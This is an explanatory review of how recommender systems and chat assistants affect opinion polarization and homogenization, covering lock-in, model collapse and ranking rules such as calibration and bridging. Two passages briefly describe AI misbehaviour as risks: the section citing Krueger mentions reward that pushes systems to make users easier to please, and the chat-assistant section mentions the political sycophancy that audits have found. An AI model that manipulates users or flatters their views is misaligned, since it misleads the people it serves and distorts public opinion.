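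In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025), simulated users can like or dislike videos and stop watching early. Populations that started mostly neutral were more susceptible to polarization, while the recommender didn't worsen polarization in populations that were already divided. Recommending viral content reduced polarization. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, though, the recommender that ranked items by popularity homogenized randomly paired users the most. Promoting popular content could therefore lower a penalty on polarization but raise a penalty on homogenization.

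### The lock-in hypothesis

Chat assistants differ from these recommenders in that one model both learns from and answers all users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to the AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own belief. They therefore count that belief twice and report it with too much confidence, and the AI passes the error on to everyone else. If a is how far the AI trusts each person and c is how far each person trusts the AI, the group is certain not to settle on the truth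 when:

(N − 1) · a · c > 1

With 100 people, the condition holds if a and c both exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call it weak, but they acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. If the AI averages its N − 1 users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes c > 1. People would then have to trust the AI's belief more than their own, regardless of the group's size.

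The researchers also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted, which drew only on the group's own beliefs. Opinions on all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Simple averaging would have brought them to the middle, so the language model must have added a slant, much like the bias b. The simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and received no new outside evidence.

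Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of real conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

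Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A fall in the variety of concepts also doesn't establish that beliefs converged, because people who write about fewer subjects may disagree about them as much as ever. The researchers suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments on their own chatbots, which would provide much stronger evidence.

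### Training on model-written text

A model's output can also become less varied without any change in people. Language models reproduce common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so a model trained on another model's text gets fewer rare examples and produces even fewer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result, model collapse, as a loss of the original distribution's diversity over successive generations.

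Chance alone can eliminate a minority view. Suppose 1% of texts on some question express the view, and the next model learns from 200 texts drawn at random. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 expresses it. If later models learn only from that model's output, the view can't return.

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) found that output stayed correct but became less diverse, depending on how much of the training data was model-written. Adding fresh data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Later results are more hopeful. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) cites work showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize these loops, and proves related results for models that train on a mixture of real and generated text. Wright and colleagues found that most families of released models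 gave more varied answers over time, so collapse isn't inevitable in practice.

Variety in models and variety in people can change separately. A model's answers can become less varied while people continue to disagree, particularly if they get their political views elsewhere. In the linear example, people become more alike although the model's accuracy never falls. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, distinguishes individual feedback loops, in which decisions change people's characteristics, from sampling feedback loops, in which decisions change which groups appear in the training data. In a sampling loop, a group can disappear from the data even if its members don't change. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how this happens in recommenders, where users whose preferences the model predicts poorly get less relevant recommendations and engage less.

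The usual remedy for model collapse is to add human-written text to the training data, but this protects people only if the text was written before the system influenced them. If AI has already made people's views more alike, their new writing will make the training data more uniform too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models how the system and people's preferences change together, whereas earlier theory had mostly held preferences fixed. It finds that this co-evolution changes where the feedback loop settles, and it offers an algorithm that steers the loop by choosing the reference data and how much of it to mix in. Its tests used image generators and GPT-2, a small language model. On a real platform, whoever chose the reference data would also influence where people's preferences ended up.

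### Measuring from a frozen reference

Before deployment, a developer should save a survey of opinions and a collection of dated human writing, and keep both unchanged. An established company can do this only from its next release onwards. The saved survey prevents the system's influence in each round of retraining from becoming part of the next round's starting point. It can't show what would have happened without the system, so the developer still has to choose a baseline. The developer should also keep surveying the original participants after they stop using the product, to avoid mistaking a change in who uses it for a change in opinion.

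The history of the models can't replace a record of the population's opinions from before deployment. Hardt shows how to estimate the strength of feedback, e, from three successive models. In the anchored example these are 5.5, 5.6 and 5.62. The second change is a fifth of the first, so e is 0.2, and the developer can predict that the model will settle at 5.625. But the same sequence would occur if the population had originally averaged 5.625 and the training had no bias. Only a measurement from before deployment can distinguish the two cases. Hardt also warns that the estimate fails if the environment changes between rounds.

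Mixing frozen data into training can stop a population's average from drifting, but it doesn't preserve the population's spread. If half the weight in each refit goes to the original average, the unanchored population settles at 6. Its SD still falls by a fifth in every round because everyone keeps moving towards a single model, so the spread needs its own penalty.

Developers should also label data that AI may have influenced. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to log the recommender's activity alongside each user's behaviour. For a chat assistant, the record could include the model version and whether a text was written by the model, edited by it, or written by someone who had just discussed the subject with the assistant. Labelling is easier when the data is collected than afterwards. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic training data, notes that earlier studies of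 model collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. Even good labels will miss people who absorbed the model's views from other people's posts.

To catch slow drift, the population penalty should compare each retraining round with the frozen reference rather than with the previous round. Before a release, the developer can also simulate several rounds of retraining to estimate the effect that a single test would miss.

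Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that extending the reward over several rounds would be a mistake, because the penalty would then have to outweigh the gain from making users easier to please. It is safer to reward each conversation only for its own results and measure the penalty over the whole sequence. A company could still reintroduce the incentive to make users easier to please by testing many versions and keeping whichever earned the most engagement over several months, because this also selects for results. It should subtract the population penalty from each version's score before choosing the winner.

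## Building population constraints into recommender ranking

A population penalty requires regular surveys, a credible baseline and a way to penalize each conversation for its share of a collective shift. Recommenders have a simpler control, the rule that ranks posts. Researchers have proposed several ranking rules to keep a feed from narrowing or dividing its users. Diversity re-ranking varies what each person sees, calibrated recommendation matches a list to the person's past choices, and bridging favours posts that people on opposing sides approve of. These rules all act on content, so whether they change opinion depends on how readers, their friends and the people who write the posts respond.

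### Diversity re-ranking

The classic rule is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed for search results in 1998. It fills a list one slot at a time and gives each slot to the item with the highest score:

score = a · relevance − (1 − a) · similarity to the closest item already chosen

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts relative to variety. Suppose a is 0.7 and the most relevant of four posts is already in the first slot.

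| Post | Relevance | Similarity to the first post | Score for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a carbon tax | 0.90 | – | already chosen |
| For the tax, with nearly the same argument | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Against the tax | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| About football | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 |

Ranking by relevance alone would have put the two supportive posts together. Re-ranking gives the second slot to the opposing post by a small margin. Software that compares vocabulary would rate the posts for and against the tax as fairly similar, since both are about the tax. If their similarity were 0.5, the opposing post would score 0.34 and the football post would take the slot. The list would still be more varied in topic, but not in political opinion.

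A designer who cares about viewpoints can instead require a minimum exposure to each one. De Pasquale and colleagues describe such a rule, which weights each post by how likely people are to see its position in the list. Suppose the three slots of a short feed have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An opposing post in the last slot has an exposure of 0.2, so a minimum of 0.3 would move it up to the second slot. Inserting posts at random would also add variety, but it should reduce engagement more than having the ranker look for an opposing post that suits the reader in other ways.

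The minimum share of exposure can apply to each user or to the average over all users. If left-leaning users see only left-leaning posts, right-leaning users see only right-leaning ones, and the two groups are the same size, each side gets half of all exposure. The platform would then meet any average minimum up to 50%, even though no user saw posts from the other side.

Even a minimum for each user may not bring opinions together. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a feed that pushes everyone above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1 towards 1, and everyone else towards 0. Mixing in random posts weakens the push, so opinions end up less extreme. But with a fifth of the posts random, their equations imply that opinions still form two camps, around 0.9 for people who stay above the midpoint and around 0.1 for people who stay below it.

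### When creators follow their audience

These rules treat the supply of posts as fixed, but professional creators adapt their content to whoever responds. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models both users and creators. It represents each user's tastes and each creator's output as a direction in a multidimensional space. Users turn towards creators they like and away from creators they dislike, and creators do the same with their audience.

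Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator has at least a small chance of reaching every user, and neither creators nor users change too fast, they end up in one cluster or two opposite ones from almost any starting point. Common diversity rules don't prevent this, and adding random recommendations guarantees the condition that causes it, since any creator can then reach any user. When every creator reaches a similar mix of users, they all chase the same average audience and grow alike. In De Pasquale and colleagues' simulation, random posts helped because the content never changed and users moved towards whatever they saw.

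Showing people less variety had the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues simulated 100 users and 50 creators for 1,000 steps and limited each user to the creators closest to their tastes. They measured polarization as the average alignment between creators, which is 1 if all of them point in the same or exactly opposite directions.

| Creators a user can see | Variety within a user's recommendations | Alignment between creators |
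|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| The closest 5 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| The closest 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Fifty creators pointing in random directions in the simulation's ten dimensions would score about 0.27, so the narrowest feed preserved roughly the platform's initial variety, but it gave each user no variety. A developer who measured diversity within each user's list would choose the first row and end up with two camps, while one who measured it across the platform would choose the last row, where users never encounter anyone else's tastes.

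Lin and colleagues also applied a diversity bonus to a model fitted to real film ratings. A larger bonus increased the average distance between creators but pushed them toward two opposite camps. Creators split evenly between opposite camps are far apart on average, so the average distance rose even as the variety of positions shrank.

The theorem doesn't give the time this takes, and real platforms may never reach that outcome. Polarization was weaker when some user traits, such as age, stayed fixed. Many creators also have commitments that don't change with their audience.

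### Calibrated recommendation

Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed a different goal in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018). If someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, about 70% of their recommendations should be romances. A ranker that maximizes accuracy tends to recommend only romances, because each romance is the safer bet. Steck's rule chooses the list with the highest value of:

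(1 − b) · total relevance − b · KL(p, q)

Here p is the mix of categories in the person's history and q is the mix in the list. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q match, and b sets the weight on matching. Steck blends a little of p into q so that the divergence stays finite when a category is missing from the list.

Suppose a reader's history is 80% left-leaning and 20% right-leaning. The best left-leaning posts have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, and the best right-leaning posts have scores of 0.60 and 0.58. With b = 0.5 and a 1% blend, the possible five-post lists compare as follows.

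| List | Total relevance | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 left | 3.90 | 0.74 | 1.58 |
| 4 left, 1 right | 3.74 | 0 | 1.87 |
| 3 left, 2 right | 3.55 | 0.09 | 1.73 |

The calibrated list keeps the one post in five that an accuracy-only ranker would drop. But the calibration rule also penalizes the more balanced list, because it penalizes departures from the reader's history in either direction. If half the readers in a population have this history and half have its mirror image, every reader gets a perfectly calibrated list and the two halves go on reading different things. Calibration therefore resembles a per-user penalty, in that it protects people from being pushed further to one side but leaves a divided population as divided as before.

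It may not even do that if the history is recent. Suppose the same reader clicks on 60% of the left-leaning posts they see and 40% of the right-leaning ones. If a list is 80% left-leaning, about 86% of their clicks will go to left-leaning posts. Calibrating the next list to those clicks makes it 86% left-leaning, and the one after that 90%. Each list matches the reader's latest clicks, but the left-leaning share keeps rising towards 100%. To avoid this, the platform could calibrate to a fixed early history, or adjust the click data for how many posts of each kind it showed.

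### Bridging and Community Notes

Bridging ranks content higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a feature on X in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections as helpful or not. X has published the algorithm that decides which notes to show.

The algorithm adapts matrix factorization, a standard method in recommenders. As De Pasquale and colleagues explain, the standard version gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, and predicts a user's interest by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The computer learns the numbers from past behaviour, so nobody has to label what they mean. Community Notes predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as:

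rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

μ is a general average, and iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The product fᵤ · fₙ captures the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. What remains is iₙ, the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. A recommender would normally use the whole prediction to find what each person will like. Community Notes discards the match and judges the note by iₙ alone. In the core version, a note appears publicly once enough people have rated it and iₙ reaches about 0.40.

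While fitting the model, the algorithm penalizes large values of iₙ more heavily than large values of f. It therefore attributes approval to viewpoint wherever possible, and a note gets a high iₙ only if raters with different viewpoints like it.

A simplified example leaves out μ, iᵤ and these penalties. Suppose 70 left-leaning raters have f = 1 and 30 right-leaning raters have f = −1. A minority makes up a tenth of each side. Everyone in that minority approves of note C, as does a fifth of everyone else.

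| | Left approves | Right approves | All raters | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Note C | 28% | 28% | 28% | 0 | 0.28 |

A simple vote would put A first because there are more left-leaning raters. Bridging puts B first, and would still do so if 70 of the raters were right-leaning.

The evidence on Community Notes mostly concerns how posts spread. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note reduced a post's later reposts by nearly half. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only a little over a tenth, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found no clear sign that introducing the feature had reduced overall engagement with misleading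 posts, and suspected that notes arrive too late. Neither result shows whether readers' opinions on the underlying questions moved closer together.

### Minority positions under bridging

Bridging would rank posts in a feed the same way it ranks notes, so a post like C would rank low. A personalized feed would at least show it to the tenth of users who want it. Because bridging gives everyone the same order, views with few supporters on either side of the main divide could become hard to find, including new views that might have won people over.

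Modeling only the main divide can also hide a smaller group's objections. The model finds whichever axis best explains the ratings, which in a two-party country will probably be party. A post that attacks a small religious minority might win approval from 85% of each party. With one axis, its iₙ would be high, and the minority's objections would hardly affect it. Adding more axes would help, but only if the minority rates enough posts for the model to detect a pattern.

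Showing everyone the same widely approved posts, like giving everyone the same answer, may bring the two parties closer but may also reduce variety within each. A post that both sides like could still move everyone's opinion 0.05 standard deviations in the same direction, enough to reverse a vote that starts at 49%.

### Feelings and opinions in field experiments

The strongest evidence that re-ranking changes people's attitudes comes from how they feel about political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the researchers' software moved these posts up or down participants' feeds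 without X's cooperation. Participants who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by two points on a 0-to-100 scale. The effect did not differ detectably between the parties.

An early version of the paper reported that seeing more hostile posts also made people immediately sadder and angrier, while rates of reposting and liking didn't change significantly. If that holds more widely, a platform could rank them lower without losing much activity.

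The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and ran for longer. Its organizers invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, and expert judges scored the finalists, who competed for a share of $60,000 in prizes. According to the Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organizers put the five winners into a browser extension that could reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' usual ranking for six months around the 2024 election. Polarization fell without a drop in engagement, according to the Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

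The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), begins its list of primary outcomes with mental health, support for partisan violence, beliefs about others' support for it, affective polarization, empathy between groups and political knowledge. None of these six is a position on a policy. The term "polarization" therefore needs care here, since a country could improve on all six while its distribution of opinion on taxes or abortion stayed the same.

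Opinions can also move while feelings don't, as in the X feed experiment, so a developer who cares about both has to measure both.

These experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most per algorithm, too few for creators to notice. If a platform used the same ranking for everyone, creators might write fewer hostile posts because hostility no longer got attention, and this would strengthen the effect. They might also learn to express hostility in ways the classifier misses. The browser extension worked only on desktop, so people who also read these platforms on their phones saw the changed feed only part of the time.

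### Rankers that take friends into account

De Pasquale and colleagues point out that diversifying each user's recommendations may have little effect on collective opinion if users talk mainly to like-minded friends. Some recent designs therefore use the social network.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recommender that picks content near the average opinion of a user and everyone within d steps in the network of people who influence that user. With d = 0, the user gets content that matches their own opinion. In the earlier example, person E, whose opinion was 8, listened to B at 4 and D at 6. With d = 1, the three opinions average 6, so E would get posts near 6 instead of 8.

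In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators who adapt to their audience, recommending content that matched each user's own opinion produced distinct clusters around the creators. Raising d reduced both clustering and user satisfaction, which the model defines as closeness between a user's opinion and the content. Setting d to 3 worked best, because it sharply reduced clustering while keeping satisfaction high. Schüepp and colleagues also simulated opinions on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, comparing d = 0 with d = 3.

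As d grows, the recommendations for different users approach the same average. If d were large enough to include all five people at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the rule would give them all posts near 5, and their opinions would bunch together. The paper measures success by the absence of well-separated clusters, so the rule could pass this test for polarization even if it homogenized opinions.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues put estimated opinions directly into the objective, with a weight on polarization. Raising that weight lowered polarization in their simulation with little loss of clicks. About half the simulated users preferred posts near their own position, so moderate posts still engaged them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect a larger loss if everybody prefers extreme posts. A comparison recommender that showed only extreme posts did worse on both polarization and clicks.

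### When varied exposure backfires

Every rule that adds opposing views relies on people moving towards those views, or at least not away from them. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) compares platforms under both assumptions. It simulates 200 people who hold opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, meet others nearby and read a feed with ten slots.

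When people only moved towards others' opinions, a feed that ignored opinion reduced the number of separate clusters from about seven, with local contact alone, to between three and four. A feed of similar opinions preserved the division. The order reversed when Araújo made people move away from any opinion more than 0.9 from their own. The feed that ignored opinion then ended with a variance of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, compared with 0.89 for a feed that sought out controversy and 0.66 for the feed of similar opinions.

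Once two camps are far enough apart to repel each other, each moves outward at a speed proportional to the share of its feed that comes from the other camp. With the camps at −0.6 and 0.6, that share is 50% in the opinion-blind feed and under 1% in the feed of similar opinions. The feed of similar opinions would take about 400 times as long to drive users to the two ends. In the simplified equations, it delays the division but does not prevent it.

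A small calculation shows the same reversal for the ranking rules. Suppose half the population is at 0.2 and half at 0.8, posts are at either 0 or 1, and reading moves people a tenth of the way towards the posts. In the last column, people instead move away from posts on the other side by a tenth of the distance.

| Feed | Share of posts from one's own side | SD if all posts attract | SD if opposing posts repel |
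|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Most relevant only | 100% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Equal exposure is the best of the three for reducing division if opponents' posts draw readers toward the opposing view, and the worst if they repel readers from it. Araújo doesn't fit the model to data and calls repulsion contested. He cites a field experiment in which Republicans who followed a stream of liberal content for a month became substantially more conservative, while the change among Democrats wasn't significant. The longitudinal study that supports repulsion concerns teenagers' taste in clothes. Another intervention that exposed people to opposing views reduced hostility, and laboratory experiments have found little sign of people moving away from views they dislike.

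A platform can test the rule without settling the general question. It can add opposing posts to the feeds of a random group, survey that group and a control group, and check which way opinions move before extending the rule. The result may depend on the topic and on whether the posts calmly explain the opposing view or insult people who disagree with it.

### Which rules constrain opinion

| Rule | What it controls | Outcome it allows |
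|---|---|---|
| Diversity re-ranking | Similarity between items in one list | Two camps, if creators adapt |
| Minimum exposure per user | Viewpoints in each list | Backlash against opposing views |
| Minimum average exposure | Viewpoints across the platform | Complete segregation |
| Calibration | Match between list and history | An existing division that persists |
| Bridging | Approval across the main divide | A shared shift, or loss of minority views |
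| Recommending near friends' average | Distance between content and local opinion | Everyone bunching together |
| Polarization term in the objective | Estimated opinions | Whatever the chosen index misses |

Only the last of these rules includes users' resulting opinions in its objective, and the evidence for it comes from 15 simulated users. The others constrain content, so they are easier to audit: an outsider can count the viewpoints in a feed without knowing users' opinions. A platform can also adopt them without running a survey. They can be combined with a population penalty, which would detect the cases in the right-hand column if the developer picks a suitable index.

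### Chat assistants and the single answer

A chat assistant usually gives one answer instead of a ranked list, but a developer could treat the arguments within that answer as the list. Diversity re-ranking would then prevent repetition, and a minimum exposure rule would reserve space for each main position on a disputed question. Someone would have to decide which positions count. The first argument would probably get the most attention, as the first post in a feed does.

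Calibration transfers badly to assistants. An assistant that matched its answers to a user's past opinions would show the political sycophancy that audits have found. If it instead calibrated across users, its answers as a whole could match public opinion while each person heard only one side, much like the users of Lanzetti and colleagues' recommender. For example, if 60% of the public supports a proposal, the assistant could argue for it to a random 60% of the people who ask and against it to the rest.

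Bridging looks more promising, because developers already train assistants on people's ratings of their answers. They could fit the Community Notes model to those ratings and reward the assistant only for iₙ, the approval that raters' viewpoints don't explain. An answer like note A, which delights one side, would then get a lower reward than one like note B. This would remove the reward for flattering whichever group supplies the most raters. But it would push the assistant towards one broadly acceptable answer, so developers would need a separate penalty on lost spread.

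An assistant writes its own content, so it is a creator as well as a recommender. Lin and colleagues' proof covers a platform with a single creator that every user sees. Under its assumptions, users who like the creator gather around it, users who dislike it gather at the opposite pole, and the creator keeps moving towards those who approve. One model that answers millions of people and is retrained on their ratings is closer to that case than any social media feed.
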